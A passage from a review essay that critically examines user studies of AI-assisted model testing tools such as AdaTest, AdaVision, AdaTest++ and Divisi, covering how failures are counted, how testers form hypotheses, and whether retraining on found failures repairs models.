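The estimate doesn't account for the different session lengths, though. Suppose someone needs three minutes to come up with a good idea and then finds one failure per minute. This person finds two failures in five minutes and seven in ten minutes, so the rate per minute is 1.75 times as high in the longer session with the same tool. If both effects were this large, the advantage would shrink from ten times to about 2.3 times. AdaTest probably did help these participants a lot, but "ten times" is not a reliable estimate.

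Ribeiro and Lundberg also checked whether the failures were real. Perspective API is correct to rate an insult as toxic, even if a participant considers the insult harmless. Six additional people judged whether they could see themselves posting statements written for their own political side. They approved statements about twice as often when the writer held the political view as when the writer was pretending to.

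This is good evidence that people are poor judges of what members of another group would say, so a company that wants to know whether its filter treats conservatives unfairly should ask conservatives to test it. One person's approval also isn't enough to establish that a failure is real, since the outside raters rejected some of these statements even though somebody had approved every one. The published approval rates compare the two kinds of writer, not the two tools, so AdaTest's advantage among statements the raters approved could be larger or smaller than ten times.

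### Nearly twice as many failures in images

The AdaVision study had a stronger baseline. Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and companies who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. After a short video and ten minutes of practice, each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a simpler version, in random order. The simpler version also searched LAION-5B and ran the model on the results, so both rounds gave people access to the same photos. Participants tested a different category in each round, such as bananas in one and brooms in the other.

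| Task | Categories | Participants | Minutes per round | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Bananas, brooms | 16 | 20 | 0.588 |
| Object detection | Bicycles, stop signs | 16 | 15 | 0.882 |
| Captioning | Kitchens, elementary schools | 8 | 20 | 0.967 |

The rules for what counted as a failure were strict. A classifier failed only if it named an object that wasn't in the photo, and a detector failed only if it missed every bicycle or stop sign. For captions, participants had to imagine a visually impaired user and ignore mistakes about numbers or colours.

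People found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision, a statistically significant difference in all three tasks. The effect size is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between people. If the improvements followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.588 would mean that about 72% of people do better with AdaVision, and 0.967 would mean about 83%. The data are too limited to conclude that AdaVision helps more with captions than with classification, because only eight people tested captions and the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.8.

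Gao and colleagues also counted bugs, which they defined as topics with at least 8 failures for object detection or 10 for the other tasks. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug, compared with 16 in the baseline round. Twelve found two or more with AdaVision, but only one did with the baseline. Participants also rated finding bugs as less difficult with AdaVision (3.05 out of 5) than without it (4.10).

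The baseline lacked three features of AdaVision, so the study can't tell us which of them helped:

- The searches no longer moved towards earlier failures.
- GPT-3 no longer suggested new topics.
- The tool no longer predicted which photos were failures and showed them first.

A separate experiment without participants suggests that the first feature matters. Gao and colleagues took 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a cyclist on the road", and labelled the first 100 photos from each kind of search. The adaptive search found more failures. But in the user study, the third feature could also have had a large effect, because people who see likely failures first can mark more of them in 20 minutes. The topic suggestions may explain why more people found two or more bugs. Of the 34 people who used them, 24 said they were helpful. A developer who wanted to build a simpler tool wouldn't know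 which of the three features to keep.

### What a failure count measures

A failure count has a clear advantage over a slice because the tester makes no claim about the model's successes, so it doesn't matter if an algorithm left them out. If a model calls "I didn't think the eggs were very good" positive, that is an error, whatever the model does with other sentences. The failures can also be useful, for example as training data for repairing the model.

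But a large number of failures doesn't mean that the model fails often. For the AdaTest study, Ribeiro and Lundberg chose topics that earlier CheckList tests had covered. In those tests, the same sentiment model got only 4% of the examples wrong in a test that included clearly positive statements, and none of the negated positive ones. The experts still found many failures in these topics within minutes. Ribeiro and Lundberg are right that the earlier tests missed real errors, but a tool that produces hundreds of sentences and shows the worst ones first will find plenty of failures even if the model gets 96% of the sentences right.

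The bugs in the AdaVision study have the same problem. Gao and colleagues define a bug as a topic on which the model fails much more often than usual, but in the user study they counted failures without dividing by the number of photos. Suppose one tester collects eight failures under "bicycles at night" after looking at 20 photos, and another collects eight under "bicycles in a city" after looking at 150. Both topics count as bugs, though the second may be no harder for the model than other bicycle photos. Even the first may not be a real weakness, because the search tends to return photos that resemble earlier failures. Checking it would require a validation sample, which Gao and colleagues gathered for some topics in a separate comparison with Domino.

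Failures per minute can also reward repetition. Someone who finds one weakness and produces 30 variations of it scores higher than someone who finds five weaknesses with one example each. To prevent this, the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting in the study with experts, and told participants in the AdaVision study to move on once a topic had reached the threshold. These rules help, but "I didn't think the pizza was good" and "I didn't think the soup was good" may still count as two failures when the model has only one problem.

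The count is therefore a reasonable measure of how quickly people can collect examples of errors. A company that wants to know whether its filter is safe to use on political comments also needs to know what the failures have in common and how often they occur. Researchers later extended AdaTest into AdaTest++ to help people find what failures have in common.

### Do suggestions still help with newer models?

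The newest model in these studies, the captioning model, dates from 2022. People may find it harder to guess what a newer model gets wrong, which would make suggestions more valuable. But the suggestions may also be unhelpful more often, especially if a model similar to the one being tested writes them.

Two newer studies address parts of this question. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 people with experience in AI auditing a tool for examining image-generating models. The tool diagrams the contents of the images and uses a language model to suggest new prompts and criteria. The study compared the full tool with three reduced versions to separate the effects of the diagram and the suggestions, which the AdaVision study couldn't do for its features. People explored more prompts, images and criteria when they had both the diagram and the suggestions than when they had neither.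 But this measures how widely they searched, and someone can look at many images without finding a real problem.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, did measure failures. In February 2026, 71 students from one university course tested a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5. They tried to provoke failures such as dangerous advice, invented product details and ignored budgets. Each student tested for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the assistance first. This avoids both problems of the study with non-experts, where the baseline always came first and got less time.

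Without assistance, 11 of the students' 248 messages (4.4%) produced a failure. With assistance, 51 of 310 did (16.5%). Both sessions were equally long, so the students found 4.6 times as many failures per minute with assistance, close to the result for experts with AdaTest. But failures were rare in both sessions. On average, students found one per 77 minutes of work without assistance and one per 17 minutes with it. Thirty students had a higher success rate with assistance, six had a lower one, and the other 35 found no failures in either session.

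These results are better evidence for suggestions in general than for the adaptive loop, because the tool's suggestions didn't yet respond to the assistant's answers. Park and colleagues added that feature after this study. During the study, the tool based its suggested messages on the product, the imagined shopper and the type of failure the student wanted to find. For example, a shopper whose mother can't afford her medication asks which supplements she could take instead.

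It is also unclear how much the suggestions themselves contributed. Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, and messages that students wrote themselves during the assisted session succeeded 12.9% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the session without assistance, the students' own messages had succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as some reported. But the 12.9% excludes 33 students who sent only suggested messages, and the students who still wrote their own may have been better at it. Six students also said the suggestions made them write similar messages instead of following their own ideas.

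The assisted session included two other AI tools, one that detected failures in the conversation and one that drafted the report. The detector reported a failure for 275 of the 310 messages, but only 51 messages counted as successful. The students could reject the detector's result, but they recorded the same type of failure for 264 of those 275 messages. If the researchers had counted every failure that a student had confirmed, the assisted session would have looked about five times as productive.

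## How do people get from observed failures to a general claim?

In 2023, an expert testing a sentiment model found that it labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. To repair the model or decide where to use it, developers need to know which other sentences it would mislabel for the same reason.

Data scientists go through four stages to work this out, according to Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *What Did My AI Learn?*. The stages build on a 2005 model by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of how analysts make sense of information, a process they call sensemaking. The wedding sentence can illustrate all four:

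1. Surprise: the model does something the tester didn't expect, such as calling the wedding sentence positive.
2. Schema: the tester collects related tests and sorts them into groups. The wedding sentence could go with "They give their best effort, but they are always late", which another expert found in a separate session.
3. Hypothesis: the tester proposes a pattern and tests it. Both experts suspected that the model misreads sentences with a positive first half and a negative second half.
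4. Assessment: the tester decides what the pattern means for the use of the model. A company that wants to analyse employee reviews, where criticism often follows praise, might reject this model.

The second stage strongly influences the third. If the tester had put the sentence in a group about weddings, the natural hypothesis would have been that the model has trouble with weddings.

Cabrera and colleagues used these stages to design AIFinnity, a tool for examining models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists then thought aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The tool's workflow matched how participants thought, and they found and validated a variety of model behaviours. But people using a tool designed around four stages will probably follow those stages, so the match is weak evidence that data scientists work this way on their own.

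### Five prompts based on how experts search

AdaTest finds failures quickly, but testers can't specify how new tests should resemble earlier ones. After the wedding sentence, its language model might generate sentences about other weddings when the tester wants more sentences with "but".

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, extended AdaTest into AdaTest++. They added a box where testers can ask for tests in plain words, a tree that shows all topics with the number of passed and failed tests in each, and an option to mark a result as "not sure".

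The researchers then watched six experts use this version on a sentiment model. All six had studied the effects of algorithms on society for more than seven years. They spent 20 minutes searching for failures from scratch and another 20 building on ones the researchers showed them.

The experts used two strategies. One was to start from what they knew about language models or the subject. For example, one expert remembered that models have trouble with negation, and another asked for controversial topics from Reddit. The other strategy was to start from a failure, guess its cause and test the guess. Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five templates for prompts, which less experienced testers can fill in:

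| What the template requests | Example |
|---|---|
| Tests of a certain type or style about a certain subject | Stereotypes about religion |
| Tests with a certain phrase and style, following an example | Sentences without openly positive words, like "She navigates competing interests" |
| Tests that fill the gaps in a sentence | "(pronoun) was a (profession)" |
| Tests similar to ones the tester has selected | Variations of three saved failures |
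| A list of the kinds of tests in a subject area | Ethnicities |

The template with gaps is the most useful for testing a hypothesis because it keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. If the model labels "He was a nurse" negative and "She was a nurse" neutral, the pronoun must have made the difference. The tester should change one gap at a time, because comparing "He was a teacher" with "They were a physicist" would not show whether the pronoun or the profession mattered.

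### Half an hour with AdaTest++

Six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, then tried the finished tool. Three tested Microsoft's commercial sentiment model for bias against groups of people. They started with 13 topics, such as age and religion, some of which already contained tests. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3, the same language model that wrote the suggestions. Everyone had 30 minutes. These are the averages per person:

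| | Sentiment model | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passed tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures from tests the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Rastogi and colleagues report 0.83 failures per minute, although the averages in the table give about 0.79. They consider this comparable to the 0.6 to 2 failures per minute in the AdaTest study, where people had an easier task with a fixed topic and starting tests. But the AdaTest++ study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the tool's new features helped anyone find more failures, or more general ones.

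The language model wrote the tests behind 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the other task. These percentages don't measure how many of the ideas were its own, because they include tests that followed a tester's suggestion. For example, one tester suspected gender bias and asked the language model for sentences in the style of recent news about female priests. The model being tested got two of them wrong, and both failures count towards the language model's share.

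The testers created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped. This suggests that a company should have several people test a model, because each will explore different areas. However, only some of the topics make a general claim about the model. In the sentiment task, people mostly sorted tests by subject, with names such as "Catholic" and "IT work", which show where somebody looked but not what the model does wrong there. People in the other task mostly sorted by the bot's behaviour, and a name such as "Model cannot do Math" is already a testable hypothesis.

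Testers also had trouble sorting their saved tests into smaller groups. Some couldn't find a satisfying way to do it and gave up, while others thought of several ways and spent time choosing between them. Students who described image slices also often disagreed about what the examples had in common, but each student had to settle on one description. A tester with a folder of 20 failures can try several groupings and test the hypothesis each one suggests.

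### Is it a failure?

Tests marked "not sure" made up 3% of saved tests for the sentiment model and 13% for the bot. For example, the sentiment model gave a positive label to a sentence about a single mother working to support her children. One tester asked the bot what 4 times 8 is if 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27. The bot answered 32, which is correct, but it's unclear whether it should have accepted the false premises.

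Rastogi and colleagues sensibly argue that such cases reveal gaps in the task's definition, which developers should fill before release. These gaps also affect general claims, because testers can't say how often the model mislabels sentences about single mothers if they can't agree on how it should label them.

Some of the tests that people confidently marked as failures are also doubtful. The instructions for the bot defined a failure as an answer that is very likely false. But the reported failures include the bot's answer that eggs are the best food for breakfast, which Rastogi and colleagues classify as a harm in how resources or opportunities are distributed. The bot may have a Western bias, but this answer isn't clearly false or obviously a case of unfair distribution. Other failures are much clearer. When a tester asked for proof that the Earth is round, the bot replied that there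 is no scientific proof and that the evidence comes from ancient myths.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to overlook evidence against it. Rastogi and colleagues saw this bias in people testing hypotheses, and report that Cabrera and colleagues had seen it too.

Two testers suspected that the bot was bad at simple arithmetic. Both ignored the questions it got right and did not save them. If the bot solves 80 of 100 such problems, a tester who saves only the failures ends up with a folder of 20 failed tests, which looks the same as the folder for a bot that can't add at all. The tree in AdaTest++ doesn't correct this impression because it counts only saved tests.

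One of the two also kept adding steps such as "+ 5" to a question as long as the bot got it right. This is a good way to find where the bot starts to fail, but someone who continues until it fails will almost always find a failure. The result supports the claim that the bot fails on long sums, which is weaker than "Model cannot do Math".

A third tester wanted to know whether the sentiment model was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences showing that bias. A sentence that insults Mormons is negative, so the model would be right to label it negative. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the tester should also have looked at unbiased sentences about Mormons. An even better test would use pairs of neutral sentences, such as "My neighbour is a Mormon" and "My neighbour is a Lutheran". If the model labels only the first negative, the religion must have made the difference.

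The tester knew that the sentences should be neutral, but found them hard to write and said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere". Rastogi and colleagues see this as a sign that people need more help writing prompts. That may be true, but the tester was also confident about a bias they had not yet demonstrated. A tool that helps people phrase their hunches should make it just as easy to find out that a hunch is wrong.

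Some testers did better. The one who asked for proof that the Earth is round used the fill-in-the-blank template to request proof of both true and false claims. Comparing the responses can show whether the bot invents evidence only for false claims. To find out whether the word "proof" causes the problem, the tester would also need to ask whether the Earth is round without using that word.

Another tester concluded that the sentiment model labels explanations of socially stigmatized situations as negative, and then tested this on new topics. A prompt about people's criminal history led to eight failures. Trying a new topic is a stronger test than collecting more examples of the old one, because a pattern that holds only for the old topic probably won't appear in the new one.

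The testers weren't entirely to blame for ignoring successes. The researchers had asked them to find failures, and AdaTest shows the worst ones first.

### Would counterexamples help?

Rastogi and colleagues proposed that future tools help people decide when they have enough evidence for a hypothesis and when to look for evidence against it. Johnson and colleagues suggested something similar, but neither study tested such a feature. The closest evidence comes from Errudite, where seeing the model's successes changed experts' minds about distractors. However, Errudite's users could query a large labelled dataset, which a tester who makes up sentences doesn't have.

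For the wedding sentence, a tool could search for sentences that praise something and then criticise it, but that the model correctly labels negative. Suppose it found "The food was great, but the service was terrible". The tester might notice that "terrible" is openly negative, while "I wasn't invited" only implies disappointment. A better hypothesis would be that the model misses implied criticism after praise.

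But a tool that showed only counterexamples would mislead people in the other direction. A model that misreads 40% of sentences with implied criticism has a serious weakness, yet a search for counterexamples could easily return 20 such sentences that it reads correctly. Counterexamples help testers improve the wording of a hypothesis, but testers still need a validation sample to find out how often the model fails.

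### Subgroups with exact definitions

Describing failures is easier with tabular data, where every example is a row of recorded features such as age and occupation. Software can define a group by a rule, such as "married and aged 45 to 65", so it is clear who belongs to it. People can still disagree about which groups matter and why the model fails on them.

In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) studied how data scientists make these choices. Their tool, also called Divisi, draws 100 random rows by default. For each row, it scores every one-feature rule that the row satisfies. It then keeps the best 50 rules for each ranking criterion, adds a second feature to them, and repeats the process to add a third. It drops rules that cover less than 1% of the data.

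The user can change the ranking criteria and immediately see a new ranking. The two most important criteria are the error rate within a group and coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside the group. In one example, a model that predicts people's income had an error rate of 11.6% overall and 25.3% on married people without capital gains or losses. This group made up 38% of the data, so it contained about 83% of the errors. A ranking by error rate alone could put this group far below a tiny one in which the model gets half of the cases wrong.

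Users can also switch off one feature of a rule to see whether it is needed to define the group. Sivaraman and colleagues did this with a dataset of prompts that can lead language models to give unsafe answers. When a prompt contained words related to both law enforcement personnel and laws, both of its recorded answers were unsafe 84% of the time. The figure was 80% for the words about personnel alone and 52% for the words about laws alone. A developer could therefore leave the words about laws out of the claim, since they add little to it.

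### What 13 data scientists chose and doubted

Thirteen data scientists used Divisi in one-hour sessions while thinking aloud. The data came from a survey of 129,880 airline passengers, with 22 features such as flight distance and ratings of the Wi-Fi. Participants first looked for groups of dissatisfied passengers. They then looked for groups on which a model made too many errors when predicting satisfaction. The model's overall error rate was 4.8%. In both tasks, they had to prepare their findings for people at the airline.

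Nine of the 13 participants had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a specialised tool. With Divisi, 11 ranked groups by their rate of dissatisfaction or errors, and seven also spent time on coverage. Six adjusted the preference for simple rules, partly because simple rules are easier to explain. One participant wanted rules that used more than one feature, covered about 10% of passengers and had the highest possible error rate.

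Six participants scanned the list for features that appeared in many groups. This is a quick way to form a hypothesis, but the groups can overlap. If poor Wi-Fi appears in ten groups, they may all describe roughly the same passengers, in which case the tenth adds almost no evidence. Divisi has a map that shows this overlap, and six of the nine people who used it removed overlapping groups. One reduced five groups to three without losing much coverage. Another saw from the map that the selected groups left out many of the model's errors.

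Five participants wondered whether the patterns were due to chance or to features that merely occur together. Divisi addresses chance by searching one part of the data and displaying results from another. But when users change the ranking, Divisi uses the second part again, so someone who tries hundreds of rankings and rules can still pick a group that stands out by chance. This is probably a minor problem with this much data. Even if Divisi displayed results from only half of the passengers, a group containing 1% of them would have about 650 people, and its error rate would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

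Features that occur together are harder to deal with, and more data doesn't help. If passengers with poor Wi-Fi also tend to have poor seats, both the poor Wi-Fi group and the poor seat group will look dissatisfied, even if only the seats matter. A participant can check this by looking only at passengers with good seats and comparing those who have poor Wi-Fi with those who have good Wi-Fi. Divisi makes this comparison easy, but the participant has to think of it.

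The study had no baseline, because data scientists have no standard method for this work. Sivaraman and colleagues also didn't test whether the findings would lead to better models. The sessions show how people choose between groups, but not whether they choose the right ones.

### What domain knowledge changes

People who know a subject have better ideas about where to look. One tester asked the question-answering bot about restaurants in Seattle, and it made some up. Someone who knows the city is more likely to notice this. Among the bot's three testers, those with more experience also found more failures, but this ordering would occur by chance one time in six. There was no such pattern for the sentiment model.

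Knowledge can also narrow the search too much. One expert whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed had looked for inequalities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team chose codes that earlier research had linked to inequalities. This choice made the work manageable, but it meant the team could not find inequalities in codes that nobody had studied.

Intuitions about a subject can be wrong too. Four of Divisi's participants expected delays to make passengers dissatisfied, but delays rarely appeared in the suggested groups. One of the four created a rule for long departure delays and found that dissatisfaction was lower in that group than in the ones Divisi had suggested. This participant looked for evidence that could prove them wrong, which the testers of the bot's arithmetic failed to do.

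Practitioners also need domain experts to judge whether a model is right for a good reason. *Shared Interest* (2021) presents a method that compares the parts of an input that influence a model's prediction with the parts that matter to people. One pattern it finds is a correct prediction based on an object's surroundings instead of the object itself. If a model recognises skin cancer partly from the skin around a mole, a dermatologist can tell whether that skin shows real signs of disease, which a machine learning engineer usually can't do. A dermatologist and a machine learning researcher who worked with the paper's team found existing methods tedious and too improvised for them to fully trust the results.

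Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so people often have to work together. *Zeno* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, who described testing a model's behaviour as a collaborative process that starts from how people will use the model. One expert in the Divisi interviews presents results to a medical expert, who makes the decisions.

A finding that is useless to one person can be valuable to another. Seven of Divisi's 13 participants noticed that the model often made wrong predictions for passengers who had given several neutral ratings. Four participants found rules with neutral ratings hard to act on, and some wanted to remove these ratings from the search. An airline manager may have little use for such rules, but a developer could have the model flag its predictions for these passengers as unreliable. If someone had removed neutral ratings from the search, the developer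 would not learn of the problem.

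## Do the failures people find lead to repairs that work?

Researchers often call a finding "actionable", but they don't always mean the same thing. One example is the hypothesis that a detector misses stop signs in snow. In the weakest sense, this hypothesis is actionable if a developer can name something to do about it, such as collecting winter photos. In a stronger sense, it is actionable if training on those photos makes the detector find more snowy stop signs. A developer who wants to release the retrained detector also needs to know that it hasn't become worse at anything else.

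The practitioners who used Barlow only named actions, and those who compared HiBug2 with its predecessor only voted on how useful its slices were for debugging. Four other papers retrained models and measured whether the weak groups improved and whether the repair made the model worse elsewhere. These are the AdaVision and AdaTest papers, *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) and *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023). Marco Tulio Ribeiro co-wrote all four, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

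### Retraining on AdaVision's failures

Gao and colleagues repaired ViT-H/14, the large image classifier that participants in their user study had tested. They used 30 topics, five for each of six objects, such as "banana on kitchen countertop" and "lemon tea with lemon". AdaVision users had found the topics for four of the objects, and one of the researchers had found the rest. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 20 images per topic, or 600 in total. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images that they had found with generic phrases such as "an image of banana". These were the results:

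| Accuracy on | Before | After generic images | After topic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New images of the 30 topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other weak topics for the same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

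The training images and the first set of test images both came from LAION-5B, so the classifier could have adapted to that collection instead of learning to recognise bananas on countertops. Its accuracy rose by 13.9 points on the Google images, compared with 18.6 on the first set, so most of the improvement carried over.

However, generic images alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points, so a developer could have got about half of the improvement without knowing anything about countertops or tea. The topic images added another 8.7 points, or 7.7 on the Google images.

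It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed to those extra points. The classifier improved by 13.7 points on topics it had not been trained on, such as bananas in fruit salad and curling brooms on ice. This improvement is useful to developers, but it suggests that other difficult photos of the same objects might have worked just as well. A third copy of the classifier, trained on 600 unsorted failures, would have shown whether grouping the failures into topics helped.

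The unchanged ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence that the repair did no harm. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if the classifier had become 10 points worse on ten of them, the average would have dropped by only 0.1 points. The control topics are a better test. Before the repair, the classifier often labelled lemons next to tea as consommé, and a bad repair could make it label consommé as lemons instead. Gao and colleagues tested it on consommé, microwaves in kitchens, witches with cauldrons and other things it might now confuse with the six objects. They found no meaningful drop in accuracy, although their appendix gives 91.2% after the repair instead of 91.9%. However, they report only the average, which would fall by just one point if accuracy on a single control topic dropped by 19 points.

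This kind of repair is harder for the stop signs in snow, because testers who marked a photo as a failure didn't record where the sign was. Someone would have to draw a box around each sign before a developer could train a detector on these photos in the usual way.

### AdaTest's repair loop

A repair can create new failures, so Ribeiro and Lundberg designed AdaTest as a loop. The user finds failures, fine-tunes the model on them, and then searches the new version for more.

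The AdaTest paper gives the example of a sentiment model that should not label neutral statements about immigration as negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". After fine-tuning on statements like this one, the model often predicted "neutral" even for strongly negative sentences about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". It seems to have learned to treat the topic of immigration as a sign that a statement is neutral. A test set with only neutral statements would have made the repair look perfect. In the next round, AdaTest found the negative statements, and training on both kinds taught the model to tell them apart.

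Ribeiro and Lundberg then compared this loop with training on examples from CheckList's templates. They counted a topic as failing if a model got more than 20% of the topic's CheckList examples wrong. Of the two models they used, the one that detects duplicate questions failed 22 of 53 topics, and the one that predicts sentiment failed 11 of 39.

For each model, the researchers chose six topics with high failure rates. In the CheckList condition, they took 50 examples per topic. With AdaTest, they started from five examples and ran the loop until failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds per topic for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced an average of 42 and 56 tests per topic, respectively.

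Training on AdaTest's data usually fixed the topics it covered, plus some others, without breaking any. For duplicate questions, about 250 tests were enough to fix 11 topics. Training on the CheckList data often broke topics that had worked before. Training on data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break topics, which is good evidence that the repeated search matters, not just the greater variety of GPT-3's sentences.

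But whether a topic counts as broken depends on the threshold, and one whose error rate rose from 5% to 18% would not count. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried other thresholds, such as 10%, and report that the comparison between the tools came out the same. On the original validation data, the duplicate-question model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.1%, which they describe as negligible. The drop is statistically significant, however, and means the model made about a tenth more errors on ordinary questions. Its accuracy on PAWS, a much harder set of question pairs, rose from 44.4% to 53.8%, whereas with the CheckList data it fell to 32.9%. Whether the gain on harder questions justifies the loss on ordinary ones depends on which questions the model will receive in use.

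### Failures that remained after the repair

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when they could hardly find any more failures with AdaTest. A different tool, such as Khani and Ribeiro's CoDev, might still find some.

CoDev trains a separate local model on examples of a single concept, such as "religion does not connote sentiment". GPT-3 then writes new sentences, and CoDev selects those on which the local model and the main model disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. A person labels these sentences, and CoDev trains both models on the labels until they agree.

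Khani and Ribeiro applied CoDev to six concepts that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already debugged for duplicate questions. It quickly revealed about five further kinds of failure per concept. One of the concepts was that becoming "a positive person" is the same as becoming "a person who is not negative". The repaired model had apparently learned a shortcut here too, because it also treated these two questions as duplicates:

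- "How can I become a mysterious person?"
- "How can I become someone with no mystery?"

Khani and Ribeiro counted kinds of failure, not how often the model failed, so the first repair may still have removed most of the errors. But their result does show that a group isn't necessarily fixed just because the tool that found its failures no longer finds any.

One repair can also undo another. For two pairs of concepts that might conflict, Khani and Ribeiro compared a model trained on the first concept with one trained on both, and labelled 50 sentences per pair on which the two models disagreed. For one pair, adding the second concept with AdaTest's data made 24 correct predictions wrong and corrected only two. With CoDev's data, it made seven wrong and corrected five. The remaining sentences were invalid or had no clear label. For the other pair, AdaTest's data made as many predictions wrong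 as it corrected. Because the researchers looked only at sentences where the prediction had changed, these numbers don't measure how common such damage is.

A repair that makes a model worse can look like an improvement if the test data were collected in the same biased way as the training data. Khani and Ribeiro simulated a user whose example reviews were always positive if they mentioned "battery life" and always negative if they mentioned "my skin". Training on more reviews with this bias raised the model's accuracy on similarly biased reviews from 86.7% to 98.6%, but lowered its accuracy on all reviews with these phrases from 82.6% to 80.7%. CoDev started from the same biased examples and reached 94.5% on all reviews with these phrases, though another model supplied the labels instead of a person.

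### From a discovered slice to a repair

In the AdaVision and AdaTest experiments, people had confirmed the failures before the repair began. The classifier failed on an average of 28.5% of new photos of the 30 AdaVision topics, compared with 1.3% of photos found with a generic phrase. Automatically discovered slices are often much weaker evidence of a failure. The same classifier failed on only 7% to 9% of photos matching Domino's automatic descriptions, even after Gao and colleagues had excluded the descriptions that made no sense.

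Retraining won't necessarily expose a false description, either. Suppose a developer wrongly believes that a classifier has trouble with bananas in baskets and trains it on 100 photos of them. Its accuracy on such photos may well rise, since even generic images improved ViT-H/14 by almost ten points on the AdaVision topics. The developer could easily mistake this for proof that baskets were the problem. To avoid this, they would need to measure the accuracy gap before retraining and compare the result with that of training on ordinary banana photos.

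He and colleagues did start from groups that an algorithm had found. Their method clusters validation examples by the tested model's own representation of them, then checks whether more data would help. It retrains the model $M$ with extra examples from a cluster $c$ to get a new model $M'$, and calculates two quantities:

$$\mathrm{GC}(c) = \mathrm{Acc}(M', c_{\mathrm{val}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M, c_{\mathrm{val}})$$

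$$\mathrm{IC}(c) = \mathrm{Acc}(M, D_{\mathrm{val}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M', D_{\mathrm{val}})$$

GC is the improvement on unseen examples from the cluster, and IC is the loss of accuracy on the validation data as a whole. A cluster is a good candidate for repair if it has a high GC and a low IC. The researchers chose a clustering method by averaging these values over the clusters with the most errors.

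Twelve people with experience of language generation systems then each received one high-error cluster and had 90 minutes to label similar sentences written by GPT-3. Training on these labels raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6% on two clusters of film reviews, and from 60.6% to 65.0% on ten clusters of sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. When the researchers combined the labels from all clusters, overall accuracy also rose slightly in both tasks.

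When He et al. repaired the ten sentence-pair clusters one at a time, five improved, four stayed the same and one got worse. With the combined labels, seven improved and three stayed the same. These results don't support their conclusion that the method improved every selected cluster. Some of the clusters are tiny. Accuracy on the worst one rose from 51.85% to 59.26%, which is consistent with the model getting two more pairs right in a cluster of 27.

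Targeting seemed to help. When the researchers started from random film reviews instead of the clusters, accuracy on the two clusters fell to 78.9%. But this success didn't depend on anyone describing a cluster correctly. Participants didn't have to rename their cluster, and the method had already chosen both the cluster and the repair.

Choosing the repair can be the hard part. In duplicate-question detection, He and colleagues found no clusters worth augmenting. They read the examples and saw that the labels were inconsistent. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. More data of this kind would not have helped, and they recommend cleaning the labels instead.

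*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about facts in language models. A model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact, can't reliably recall it, or can recall it but not apply it. Each problem calls for different training, so knowing which questions the model gets wrong isn't enough to choose the right training. The paper's automated system scored 5.17 points higher when it also estimated the model's state of knowledge than when it used only the location of the weakness.

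None of these experiments let practitioners choose their own repair for a discovered slice and then measured the result. The closest case with a working team, from Ribeiro and Lundberg, started from adaptive tests instead. Machine learning scientists at a large software company were building a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". They had already used CheckList to find failures and GPT-3 to write training data to address them. With AdaTest, two team members found many new failures in an hour, including some they thought they had fixed. One of them then spent about three hours on the repair loop.

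The researchers measured the result on two new datasets from sources the team hadn't trained on. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

| | Original model | Team's earlier repair | Repair with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| Dataset 2 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 76.5 |

This is an impressive result for three hours of work, and the new sources make the test realistic. But it comes from one person on one team, and the overall score doesn't show whether each failure they identified was fixed.

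Some slice discovery tools are designed to help developers both find failures and repair them. *SliceTeller* finds slices, estimates the trade-offs of improving some slices at the expense of others, and lets developers choose between versions of a model. Its evaluation includes two use cases from real product development. Use cases can show that developers are able to work this way, but not how often they pick a repair that works. *Slicing, Chatting, and Refining* presents ConceptSlicer, which groups images by the visual concepts they contain. Its evaluation includes interviews with eight domain experts and machine learning practitioners. Interviews can show whether the slices make sense to people, but checking whether a repair worked requires testing the retrained model.

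## Are failure descriptions written by models more useful to people?

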